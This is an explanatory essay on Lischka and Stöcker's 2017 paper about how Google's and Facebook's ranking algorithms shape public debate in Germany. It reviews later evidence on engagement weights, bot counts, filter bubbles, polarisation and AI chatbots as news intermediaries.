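# Lischka and Stöcker's 2017 paper on algorithms and public debate

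## The paper, its authors and the surveys it starts from

Search engines and social networks carry a growing share of the news that people read and argue about online. They write little of it, but their software selects from what others have published and sets the order in which each user sees it, a job that editors do at a newspaper or broadcaster. In June 2017 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh, Germany, published a working paper on how this affects public debate. In *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* ("The digital public"), Lischka and Stöcker (2017) reviewed the existing research and argued that Google, Facebook and similar services treat people's quick reactions as a measure of relevance, and that these reactions are a poor guide to truth, diversity or social integration, the values by which Germans had usually judged their media. A full English translation, Lischka and Stöcker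 (2018), *The Digital Public*, followed in January 2018.

Both authors came from journalism. Konrad Lischka, born in 1979, had been deputy head of the internet desk at Spiegel Online, a large German news site. He then worked on digital policy in the state chancellery of North Rhine-Westphalia and joined the foundation as a project manager in 2016. Christian Stöcker, born in 1973, has a doctorate in cognitive psychology. He wrote for Spiegel Online from 2005, ran the internet desk from 2011 and became professor of digital communication at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences in 2016. His training in psychology is evident in the paper, much of which relies on the difference between fast and considered thinking.

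Lischka and Stöcker's paper was volume 3 of *Impuls Algorithmenethik*, the foundation's series on the ethics of algorithms. Earlier papers in the series covered automated decisions in fields such as law enforcement and education, and a way to estimate how strongly such decisions can affect people's place in society.

Lischka and Stöcker disclose their interests in two footnotes. Arvato, the company whose staff checked reported posts for Facebook in Germany, belonged to the Bertelsmann group, in which the foundation is a shareholder. This gave the foundation an indirect stake in Facebook's business, though the paper is critical of Facebook. Stöcker was also working on PropStop, a project supported by the federal research ministry that was looking for ways to detect and stop automated propaganda. That work is relevant to the paper's discussion of bots, programs that pose as human users. Lischka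 and Stöcker treat bots as a serious problem but concede that nobody knew how much they affected people's votes.

### Why 2017

Donald Trump won the American presidency in November 2016. During the campaign, invented stories, including one that Pope Francis had endorsed him, drew more reactions on Facebook than reliable reports did. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, at first denied that his company had affected the election, then promised to work against hoaxes. On 31 January 2017 Facebook announced new ways of recognising "authentic content". Researchers studying Twitter activity before Britain's June 2016 vote to leave the European Union found that under 1% of the accounts using campaign hashtags had sent almost a third of the tweets. Lischka and Stöcker (2017) wrote in *Etwas Empirie* ("Some empirical evidence"), which announced a talk for May 2017, that the debate had plenty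 of strong slogans, such as "filter bubble" and "fake news", but too little evidence.

The paper opens with a quarrel between William Shatner, the actor who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*, and David Gorski, a cancer doctor. Shatner had recommended an autism organisation to his 2.5 million Twitter followers. Gorski politely explained that the organisation was controversial because it had long maintained that vaccines cause autism. Shatner searched for Gorski on Google and shared what he found, including an article from a conspiracy site that called Gorski a paid shill of the vaccine industry. When someone asked why he had not linked to the accurate Wikipedia entry, Shatner answered that the other page had ranked higher in his results.

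Lischka and Stöcker draw from this a distinction they use later. A ranking is often descriptive, recording, for instance, which links people have clicked most, but many users read it as normative and take a high place as a mark of quality. One celebrity's case can show how this mistake works but not how common it is, and Lischka and Stöcker add that only about 2% of German internet users regularly got information from Twitter.

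They then ask how the new platforms change public debate. They answer that the platforms already have a large, though not decisive, influence, and that they determine relevance by immediate audience reactions far more than editors do. They also ask whether what reaches people through the platforms is good enough, in quality and diversity, for democratic decisions. Their answer is mostly no, because immediate audience reactions are impulsive and easy to distort. Finally, they ask how the platforms could be designed better, and propose access for outside researchers, a greater variety of ranking methods, a professional ethic for developers and better-informed users. They ran no survey or experiment of their own, and they call the result a "first tentative contribution".

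### What counts as an intermediary

German media researchers use the word *Intermediäre*, intermediaries, for services that stand between users and other people's content. The word had no settled meaning, so the authors compared the five services that German users named most often as sources on current events: Google, Facebook, YouTube, WhatsApp and Twitter. Out of that comparison came three criteria. An intermediary in their sense

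1. mediates between third parties (private people, journalists, companies, politicians) whose exchanges give rise to public debate;
2. passes on or makes accessible what those third parties have produced, re-grouping it by its own principles of relevance;
3. uses algorithmic decision-making to assess relevance and to select what it displays.

In a talk in Munich that October, *Wie algorithmisch sortierte Intermediäre wirken*, Lischka (2017) summed up the definition by saying that such services separate publication from reach. Anyone can publish, but whether a post finds an audience depends on the software and on other users.

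The authors left out two obvious features. They disregard whether a service stores the content itself, as YouTube does, or mostly links to it, as Google does. They also disregard whether users keep profiles and lists of friends, since Google ranks pages for people who have neither.

Lischka and Stöcker exclude WhatsApp because it does not rank messages, although almost three quarters of German internet users opened it every day. Users see everything their contacts send, and the only signal that counts is whether two people are in contact. Lischka and Stöcker therefore consider WhatsApp closer to e-mail or a mailing list than to Facebook, which had stopped showing users everything years before.

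Lischka and Stöcker take the term algorithmic decision-making, or ADM, from the computer scientist Katharina Zweig. It means an automated process that first assesses a situation or a person, or predicts how likely something is, and then triggers an action that affects people directly. Facebook's software does both when it estimates that a user will respond to a cousin's holiday photo and puts the photo at the top of her feed. A selection is personalised if it differs from user to user because it draws on data about each of them. In their view, software can shape opinion without personalisation. A site would still shape opinion if it showed every German-speaking visitor the same list of the day's twenty main topics, compiled by software from user behaviour.

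Eli Pariser, an American author, coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the "unique, personal universe of information" that personalising filters create for each user. Lischka and Stöcker write that Pariser's filters roughly match what they call ADM. This is a little loose, because their ADM also includes the list of twenty topics that is the same for everyone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein was already writing in 2001 about people who hear only what they choose and what comforts them, and he came to call these closed worlds "information cocoons". He had people's own choices in mind more than software. An echo chamber, a group whose members mostly meet views they already hold, is closer to Sunstein's concern than to Pariser's, because people can build one by choosing their friends and sources, without a ranking. Whether filter bubbles or echo chambers exist on a scale that matters is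 a question for the studies of users.

The paper's underlying standard is *Teilhabe*, translated as "participation". It covers the equal inclusion of people and organisations in political decisions and in the forming of political will, and a fair share for everyone in social, cultural and economic life. Public debate falls under it because people form their political will partly through media. The authors can therefore fault a ranking even if it satisfies every user, because pleasing each person separately is a different aim from balancing the needs of many.

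### How two surveys yield one verdict

The paper's usage figures are from 2016. According to the polling firm TNS Infratest, just over 57% of German internet users kept up with current events through intermediaries. Almost 40% used search engines for this, a little over 30% social networks, 9% video sites and 8.5% messaging services. Google and Facebook accounted for most of this use, reaching 37.9% and 24.1%, while Microsoft's Bing and Twitter each reached around 2%. Counting all purposes, over 95% of internet users used at least one intermediary a day.

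On a slide from the May talk, Lischka and Stöcker compare the 57% with a second survey, in which 51% of internet users named television as their main source of news and 6% named social media. They conclude that intermediaries are relevant to the forming of opinion, but not decisive. Intermediaries have a large influence because of their reach, but it isn't decisive because they rank low among main sources of news.

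The step is reasonable, but the numbers fit together less well than they seem to. The 57% includes messaging services, which the paper's definition later excludes. This makes little difference, because more than 48% would remain even without everyone who used a messenger for news. The 6% is a bigger problem because it covers only social media. It leaves out search engines, the most widely used intermediaries, and a person who reaches a newspaper's site through Google may well name the newspaper. The paper reports that over 54% of those who got information online regularly reached the content of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters through search engines or social media, which hints that this happens often. Both surveys measured habits, from which Lischka and Stöcker inferred an influence on people's opinions.

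Lischka and Stöcker cautioned that the figures described only 2016 and that younger people relied on intermediaries far more. In the United States, where they thought developments were slightly ahead, 44% of adults already got news from Facebook more often than "rarely".

The two English versions of Lischka and Stöcker (2017), *The digital public*, differ on whether intermediaries have had a large influence on public opinion. According to the English summary at the back of the German paper of June 2017, which the foundation also issued separately, they have had "neither a large nor defining influence". In the full translation of January 2018, they have had "a large but not defining influence". The German conclusion is "einen großen, aber bislang nicht entscheidenden Einfluss" (a large, but so far not decisive, influence), so the summary is a mistranslation. The wrong sentence still appears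 on the foundation's site reframe[Tech], where it introduces links to both full papers. Both English versions also omit *bislang* ("so far"), which Lischka and Stöcker used to mark their conclusion as provisional.

After the translation, Stöcker and Lischka wrote a short English article, *Digital public* (2018), for the website The Conversation in February 2018. The foundation lists the translation in its catalogue under Stöcker's name alone, as Stöcker (2018), *The Digital Public*, and assigns it to a project on the ethics of algorithms that ran until 2022.

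### The figures in 2026, and the case of chatbots

The 6% came from the German part of the Digital News Report, a yearly survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. The latest German edition is Hölig, Behre and colleagues' *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* (2026). The Hans-Bredow-Institut reported in its summary, *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026), that 36% of German internet users now get news through social media and 5% through AI chatbots. The 36% is not far above the 30-odd percent that TNS Infratest found for social networks in 2016, although the two surveys differ too much for a precise comparison. The 5% is not comparable with the old 6% either, because the 5% counts all users of a source and the 6% counts only those who put it first.

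The change has gone further elsewhere. *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that 54% of respondents across 48 countries used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' websites and apps. German habits have moved in the same direction, but more slowly, and calling the influence of intermediaries "large" is, if anything, safer now than it was in 2017.

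The Decoder reported in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* that weekly use of chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10% worldwide. But German users mostly ask chatbots about other things. North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, surveyed 2,009 of them for *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026) and found that 56% asked about everyday and household matters and 48% about health.

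A chatbot that searches the web before it answers partly meets the 2017 paper's criteria for an intermediary. It meets the third, because software picks the pages and judges their relevance. It meets the second only in part, because it re-groups other people's content but gives the user a newly written text. Google's results page also gave only excerpts, which Lischka and Stöcker did not count against it, but those excerpts were in the publishers' own words. The case is weakest on the first criterion, because publishers supply the material but users seldom visit their sites. According to The Decoder, only 4% of users regularly click through to the original sources. A chatbot that answers from its training data alone, without searching or linking, meets neither of the first two criteria.

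German regulators have met the same difficulty. In recommendations on media law, die medienanstalten (2026), the joint body of the state media authorities, describe intermediaries as services that sort and display content, and suggest considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content. They have also published a legal opinion on the mixed case of AI applications inside search engines, Oster and Busch (2026), *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*.

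Chatbots also pose different risks. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW points to research in which they repeated false claims from disinformation campaigns and reproduced political bias from their training data. Both can happen without large numbers of users reacting impulsively. When a chatbot searches the web, however, it depends on a ranking, so Lischka and Stöcker's 2017 question about how software measures relevance still applies.

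## What company documents show about ranking by Google and Facebook

Neither Google nor Facebook had published its ranking software when Lischka and Stöcker wrote their paper, so they pieced together how the rankings worked from what the companies had said in public. They used help pages, blog posts by product managers and Google's handbook for the people it pays to test search results, along with press reports and a few outside studies. From these sources they could list signals, the things a service measures to estimate relevance, but they could not tell, and do not claim to know, how much each signal counts. Two services could use the same signals and still produce very different feeds if one counted a comment as thirty likes and the other as two.

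### News values and signals

Lischka and Stöcker compare these signals with the criteria that editors use, which researchers call news values. The American journalist Walter Lippmann described a first set in 1922. In the German media scholar Siegfried Weischenberg's version, newsworthiness depends on an event's significance, meaning its extent and consequences, and on the public's interest in it. Interest depends on how near and recent the event is, how prominent those involved are, and whether it has human appeal. Significance counts for more in political and business news, while interest counts for more in celebrity news.

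Editors also guess at what their audience will like, but they can put a change in pension law on the front page solely because it is significant. Under the signals that Lischka and Stöcker found, a story has little chance of ranking high for that reason alone.

| What the service looks at | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Query, presumed intention, location | Past likes and hides, viewing time, profile details |
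| Tie to the publisher | None listed | Friendship, clicks, comments, page visits |
| The content | Words, title, web address, age of the page | Format (photo, video, text), topicality |
| Other users | Links from other sites, clicks, quick returns to the results | Likes, comments, shares, hides, viewing time |
| Human evaluation | Paid raters | Paid evaluators, user surveys, checks of reported posts |

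Google said it used more than 200 signals to rank pages. One of its managers named a page's content and the links pointing to it as the most important. "Content" here means things like which words appear where, and has little to do with whether a page is accurate. The raters come closest to editorial judgement. One outside expert put their number at over 10,000, and they use a 160-page handbook to judge how expert and trustworthy a page is and how well it meets the query. Their scores do not directly move a page up or down, but Google uses them, for example, to evaluate experimental changes to the ranking.

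Facebook usually has no search query to work from, so it has to infer what people want from what they do. Even a post's format matters only in relation to the user, so someone who has reacted to photos gets more photos. Lischka and Stöcker conclude that, by Facebook's logic, nothing about the content itself could justify a high ranking. This is a slight overstatement, because they also report that Facebook had trained software on evaluators' judgements of how informative and trustworthy posts were, though nobody outside the company knew how much those judgements counted.

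### Why reactions are a poor measure

People can react to a post for reasons unrelated to the information in it. Lischka and Stöcker borrow a distinction from German media research between managing information, relationships and one's own identity. Someone who likes an article a friend posted about nuclear power may be greeting the friend or showing their own position on the issue, and the click looks the same in the data. Lischka and Stöcker expect relationship and identity motives to matter less in search, where people usually want an answer.

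The paper's best example is the "super hiders". Facebook used hidden posts to judge relevance, treating them as a sign of dislike, until someone noticed in 2015 that 5% of users accounted for 85% of all hidden posts. These people hid nearly everything, including posts they had just commented on. When Facebook surveyed them, it found they were quite content. They were tidying their feeds, as other people clear an inbox.

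Facebook then changed how it interpreted hiding, so the case also shows that a company can correct a faulty signal. Similarly, it began to count the time people spent on a story without clicking after its paid evaluators revealed that people often don't click on shocking stories they consider highly relevant. But both times, the company found the error by asking people, and more data on clicks would not have exposed it.

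Lischka and Stöcker base their psychological argument on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. System 1 serves people well in much of daily life, but it tends to accept suggestions uncritically and exaggerate how likely extreme events are. Lischka and Stöcker argue that clicks, likes and pauses in scrolling most likely come from System 1. A ranking built on them reproduces System 1's errors and makes them look like objective measurements. The design of the services also encourages quick reactions. B. J. Fogg's laboratory at Stanford studied how software can change behaviour, and one of its alumni, Nir Eyal, advises developers to remove every obstacle between a user and the desired action, which also removes moments when the user could stop to think.

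The qualifier "most likely" is important here because Lischka and Stöcker cite no study that measured how people think while they click "like". They also mention, but do not settle, a long dispute among psychologists over whether quick rules of thumb are errors at all.

Lischka and Stöcker's remaining objection, which does not depend on psychology, is that users can react only to what the ranking has already shown them, so their reactions are not independent evidence of what they would have chosen. In March 2008 Facebook introduced "People You May Know", which suggests acquaintances to add as friends. According to a study by Malik and Pfeffer, the number of new links between users nearly doubled. Facebook uses ties between users as a ranking signal, so the feature changed what Facebook was measuring.

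An invented example shows how weights and feedback work together. A service shows two posts to 100 people each. Post A explains why a hospital is closing. People read it for a minute on average, 100 minutes in all, and leave 4 comments. Post B insults the health minister. People read it for 12 seconds on average, 20 minutes in all, and leave 20 comments. If the service gives one point for each minute of reading and one for each comment, A leads by 104 points to 40. If it gives ten points for each comment instead, B leads by 220 to 140 with the same reading times and comments.

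Now the service shows the leading post to 1,000 new people and the other to 200, and both groups react as the first readers did.

| Invented example, ten points per comment | Viewers | Minutes read | Comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, post A | 100 | 100 | 4 | 140 |
| Round 1, post B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| Round 2, post A | 200 | 200 | 8 | 280 |
| Round 2, post B | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 2,200 |

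B's lead has grown from 80 points to 1,920 because more people saw it. If the service went back to one point per comment for the second round, B would still lead, by 400 to 208. Dividing each score by the number of viewers would fix this fault, but other feedback loops would remain, for instance if people are more willing to comment where others already have.

Real services rank posts by predictions instead of simple totals. They estimate how likely each user is to react to each post, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). The estimates are based on past reactions, so the feedback loop remains. Narayanan adds that companies may want satisfied users or even a healthier society, but nobody can trace such an outcome to one post shown at one moment, whereas they can measure engagement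 every time. Lischka and Stöcker rightly complain that clicks and viewing time leave out impartiality, gains in knowledge and consensus, but those are hard to measure post by post.

Lischka and Stöcker's standard is participation, so they would object even to a ranking that measured each person's wishes perfectly. Facebook wrote in 2016 that its business was matching people with the stories they found most meaningful, not picking the issues the world should read about. Under that principle, a lie that many people like is a good match, however accurately Facebook measures what they like.

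### Bots, and the trouble with counting them

Software can also fake the reactions. Lischka and Stöcker cite an estimate by Bessi and Ferrara that about 400,000 bots were active on Twitter during the 2016 American election campaign and produced around a fifth of the conversation about it. Another team attributed about a third of the pro-Trump activity to bots and other highly automated accounts. If bots repeat a message often enough, a ranking algorithm may count the repetition as interest and show the message to real people, whose reactions then spread it further.

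The counts have not aged well. Bessi and Ferrara relied on Botometer, a program developed at Indiana University that compares an account with others already labelled as human or automated and gives it a score. To turn scores into a number of bots, researchers have to choose a threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that this makes the method circular. If x stands for an account's features, the best rule is to call the account a bot only when

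p(bot) × p(x | bot) > (1 − p(bot)) × p(x | human).

Here p(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts. When bots are rare, even an odd-looking account probably belongs to a person, so the threshold should be high. But the share of bots is what the study set out to discover. The choice matters because bots and people have more than a few features in common.

Gallwitz and Kreil then checked flagged accounts by hand. An earlier study had reported that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. They checked every 2,500th account on their list of supposed bots, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than a fifth of these accounts had posted only one tweet. They also obtained the list from a study of tweets about vaccines and checked 121 accounts. They found no sign of automation in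 116, many of which belonged to doctors and researchers. The other five were partly automated but harmless, such as a feed of job advertisements. They concluded that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot.

Botometer's makers had already answered earlier critics in *Botometer 101* (2022). Yang, Ferrara and Menczer conceded that the tool performs poorly on inactive and unfamiliar accounts, but accused some critics of picking small samples with many errors to dismiss a whole field. Cresci, Yang and colleagues replied directly to Gallwitz and Kreil in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They object that Gallwitz and Kreil tested the tool on public figures, whose accounts are not typical, changed their criteria for a bot partway through, and condemned all bot research after examining one tool.

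The last objection is sound. The one about public figures applies to a separate test, in which Botometer had flagged 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter, and doesn't affect the hand-checked samples. The complaint about criteria is partly fair, since many researchers count any partly automated account as a bot, but it doesn't justify the numbers. Eleven further accounts in the vaccine sample no longer existed. Even if all eleven had been bots, adding the five automated feeds would bring the total to 16 out of 132.

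*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) cites an independent test in which Botometer recognised over 90% of the accounts in most collections of known bots. That figure doesn't measure how often the tool mistakes people for bots, which is the error that inflates a count. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, found both missed bots and people mistaken for bots, especially in languages other than English. A new count would be difficult because Twitter, now called X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023, as Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) note in *Social Bots*.

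So the estimates that there were 400,000 bots and that they produced a fifth of the conversation are unreliable. Bots may still have been present, because Gallwitz and Kreil checked only the accounts that Botometer had flagged, not those it had classed as human. The mechanism that Lischka and Stöcker describe remains possible, at an unknown scale. Their main argument does not depend on it, since the super hiders were people who distorted a signal without meaning to.

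### What leaks and published code have added

Facebook changed its ranking in early 2018, within a year of the German paper. Rachel Metz of CNN Business reported from internal documents that users were commenting, liking and sharing less in late 2017, and that the company responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions". The points it assigned to each type of interaction became public in 2021, after the former employee Frances Haugen leaked company papers. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes them from the Wall Street Journal: one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a share without text, and thirty for a significant comment or message. Multipliers then raised or lowered these values depending on the relationship between the people involved.

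Lischka and Stöcker had listed nearly everything in this formula, including the tie between user and publisher, but not emoji reactions. They also could not have known how much the weights varied, with some reactions worth thirty times as much as others. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, the year Lischka and Stöcker's paper came out. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger impression. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post's presentation of the story, whose headline singled out anger although "love" and "haha" earned the same five points.

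Some employees had doubts early on, and one warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. According to the part of Merril and Oremus's article that Machine Learning Times reprinted, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. By September 2020, an emoji was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

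Facebook gave the most points to comments, which take more effort than a click, yet a 2019 report summarised by Nieman Lab found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns. This supports the claim that reactions are a bad guide to quality. It also suggests that slowing users down may help less than Kahneman's two systems imply, because people can put a lot of effort into angry comments too.

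Twitter went further than Facebook and published part of its ranking code in March 2023. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that the data, model weights and key parameters were missing. An accompanying file gave some values: a like was worth half a retweet, and a reply was worth 27 retweets. According to helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a reply that the original author engaged with was worth about 75 points, while a user's report against a post took away about 369. Negative reactions can thus count for far more than positive ones, so a group like the super hiders could be very powerful.

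X released new code on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised to do so every four weeks, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. Another version followed in May. According to the accompanying description, xAI's *X algorithm*, a model predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. Platforms differ in which reactions they favour. Narayanan writes that YouTube switched from clicks to expected watch time in 2012 because rewarding clicks had filled the site with misleading preview images. But the R Street Institute (2025), an American think tank, still says each platform defines relevance through engagement data and user behaviour, much as Lischka and Stöcker did in 2017.

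Lischka and Stöcker's method of listing signals now fits X less well. In 2023, X's engineers still worked with hundreds of hand-made features, each of which an outsider could in principle have named. The company says that it has since removed them all, and that a single large model now determines what matters from each user's history of engagement. The public code shows how X combines the model's predictions, but researchers would have to run experiments on the trained model with real users' histories to find out why the model predicts that a particular user will react to a particular post.

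## What studies of users found about emotion, filter bubbles and polarisation

A ranking's signals, or even its code, are not enough to show how it affects the people who use it, so Lischka and Stöcker turned to research on users. Most of it was observational, meaning researchers recorded what people posted, shared or read without changing anything.

### Emotion and reach

Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan collected 5,636 posts and 36,397 comments from the Facebook pages of seven German parties between March and September 2011. Their software counted positive and negative words, such as "hurray" and "disappointed", and rated the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 5. More negative posts drew more comments, but more positive posts did not. The comments also tended to take on the tone of the post.

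The same two researchers found a less clear pattern on Twitter, where they examined 165,000 tweets from before the 2011 German state elections in Berlin, Baden-Württemberg and Rhineland-Palatinate. Emotional tweets got more retweets and got their first retweet sooner, but negative tweets did better than positive ones only in Berlin.

How often a post is shared may depend more on who it is about than on how negative it is. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, which found that people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. Language about opponents had nearly five times the effect on sharing that negative language had.

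People may also share things they haven't read. In 2013 the web analytics company Chartbeat found only a weak correlation between how often an article was tweeted and how far people read into it. Lischka and Stöcker point out that such data describe articles, not individual readers, so the people who tweeted an article may still have finished it.

### Filter bubbles before 2017

In 2015 Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who all worked for Facebook, used the company's data to test Pariser's idea of the filter bubble. They found that ranking made people less likely to see "cross-cutting" posts, which lean towards the other political side, than posts that matched their own views. The difference was 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals, in relative terms. If the ranking showed users 100 of every 1,000 available posts that matched their politics, it would show conservatives about 95 of every 1,000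 cross-cutting posts and liberals about 92. The researchers concluded that people's own choices did more than the ranking to keep opposing views away.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci objected to that comparison. She thought the effect of the ranking was the new and important finding and should be considered on its own. She was right that a larger cause does not cancel a smaller one, especially since the ranking learns from people's choices. But a reduction of 5% or 8% does not amount to a separate information world. The study also covered only the small minority of American users who had declared themselves liberal or conservative on Facebook, as Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) note in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

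Flaxman, Goel and Rao studied the news reading of 50,000 American internet users between March and May 2013. Articles that people reached through social media or search engines were associated with more ideological segregation than articles they reached directly on news sites, but also with more exposure to opposing views. Both can be true because segregation is the distance between different people's reading, while exposure is the variety within one person's. A liberal who opens only the New York Times home page sees nothing from Fox News. If she also follows links from friends, her reading may move further left on average and still include the occasional Fox article. Both effects were modest, and people read most of their news directly on the sites of their favourite, usually mainstream, outlets.

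Lischka and Stöcker add that these data predate the 2016 campaign. Benkler and colleagues analysed 1.25 million stories published from April 2015 up to the election. They found a separate right-wing media network, centred on the site Breitbart, that relied on social media to spread its stories. This network looks more like an echo chamber than a filter bubble.

### Polarisation and age

Political scientists distinguish disagreement about policy from affective polarisation, the dislike of people who support other parties. Iyengar and Westwood had Republicans and Democrats award scholarships to fictional school-leavers, and the applicants' party influenced the choices more than their grades did. They also reported that affective polarisation in the United States had grown over four decades, so the growth began long before Facebook.

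Boxell and colleagues combined nine measures of polarisation into one index and compared age groups. Between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over, but by only 0.05 among adults under 40. Polarisation rose most among the people least likely to be online, which is strong evidence that the internet was not the main cause up to 2012. It is weaker evidence about algorithmic ranking, because the data stop early and because ranking can affect older people indirectly. Journalists use social media as a source, and their reports reach people who have never used Twitter.

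### Ranking or choice

None of these designs can separate the effects of ranking from those of users' own choices. Angry posts may get more comments because the service shows them to more people, or because followers of political parties like angry posts and would have commented just as much on an unsorted list. Lischka and Stöcker concede that the studies of emotion cannot settle this. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, give the example of YouTube, whose recommendations many people suspected of gradually leading viewers to extreme videos. Later researchers found that viewers often reached these videos through subscriptions or links on other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them.

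An experiment can separate the two because researchers assign feeds to users at random. Lischka and Stöcker could draw on three well-known experiments, but none of them tested an ordinary ranking.

In early 2012 Kramer, Guillory and Hancock altered the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positive ones. People who saw fewer emotional posts of either kind also wrote less afterwards, so a company that wants its users to post more has a reason to show them emotional posts. The experiment measured only the words people posted, so Lischka and Stöcker go too far when they conclude that Facebook changed its users' mood. Someone whose friends write gloomy posts may do the same without feeling any worse.

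Bond and colleagues studied a message urging people to vote, which Facebook showed to 61 million users before the 2010 American congressional elections. They estimated that it led 340,000 more people to vote, or 0.14% of the electorate. That is roughly one extra vote for every 180 recipients, which could decide a close race. But the message was a direct appeal and had nothing to do with how Facebook sorted posts.

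Epstein and Robertson showed voters in the United States and India search results that favoured one candidate, and concluded that such a ranking could shift 20% of undecided voters. Katharina Zweig, whose definition of algorithmic decision-making Lischka and Stöcker use, criticised the method and put the effect at 2% to 4%. She still thought an effect of that size important, especially in countries with first-past-the-post elections. Search rankings have this effect because few people look far down the list. In one study, 91% of participants never went beyond the first page of results. Because Epstein and Robertson manipulated the rankings themselves, their study is not evidence that Google influenced voters in this way.

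### The conclusion of 2017

Lischka and Stöcker concluded that users' choices, ranking and psychological factors together lead to more polarisation, "at least among a subset of users", in both the content they see and their social and political attitudes. Ranking is one factor among several, but it interacts with all the others and may magnify them.

The conclusion as worded is hard to refute, since almost any result will fit some subset of users. But it rests on two claims that researchers can test separately: that filters narrow what people see, and that ranking by reactions favours emotional content. A service could do either without the other, for example by showing people only calm articles they agree with, or by showing them posts from their opponents that make them angry.

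### Do filters narrow what people see?

During the 2020 American election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram. The first results appeared in 2023. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook feed from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, and 14.7% from sources that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. The median share of political posts was only 6.9%.

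These figures don't measure how much of the imbalance came from the ranking. To test its effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some volunteers a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the ranked feed on Facebook and 48.1% of the chronological one. The share from opposing sources was also lower in the chronological feed, at 18.7% against 20.7%. In both feeds, people saw about 2.6 times as much from their own side as from the other. The ranking had mostly displaced sources without a clear leaning.

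Another study from the project is less reassuring. González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that 208 million American users could have seen on Facebook with what they did see and what they reacted to. According to Iyer, liberals and conservatives moved further apart at each step. But this study was also observational and could not separate the effect of the ranking from that of the friends, pages and groups that had posted the links. Posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what users saw.

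On X, the ranked feed showed some users more posts from the opposing side than the chronological feed did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the feeds of several hundred American users in 2023. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in the ranked feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. Among Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. A feed that favours the same side for everyone is a different problem from the filter bubble Pariser described. The posts of political activists fit his account better, because the ranking favoured each user's own side more strongly there.

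There is little evidence for filter bubbles. Many people see mainly what their own side posts, but their friendships and subscriptions already create this imbalance, and algorithmic ranking seems to add little to it.

### Does ranking by reactions favour emotional content?

The evidence for this claim is better. In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. The comparison therefore takes into account whom people chose to follow, which the older studies of emotion did not.

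| Ranked compared with chronological feed | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

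A standard deviation measures how much the scores usually vary, so the difference in anger was almost half the usual variation. The last row supports Lischka and Stöcker's argument about fast and considered thinking, because Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that people, when asked, wanted less than those in the chronological feed.

But users' considered choices were partisan too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what each user said they wanted, the feeds contained less anger but also fewer tweets from political opponents. The re-sorting removed hostility towards the user's own side but not towards the other. The study had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking, so a larger pool might have contained more civil posts from opponents. Still, ranking tweets by what people say they want could make feeds both calmer and more one-sided.

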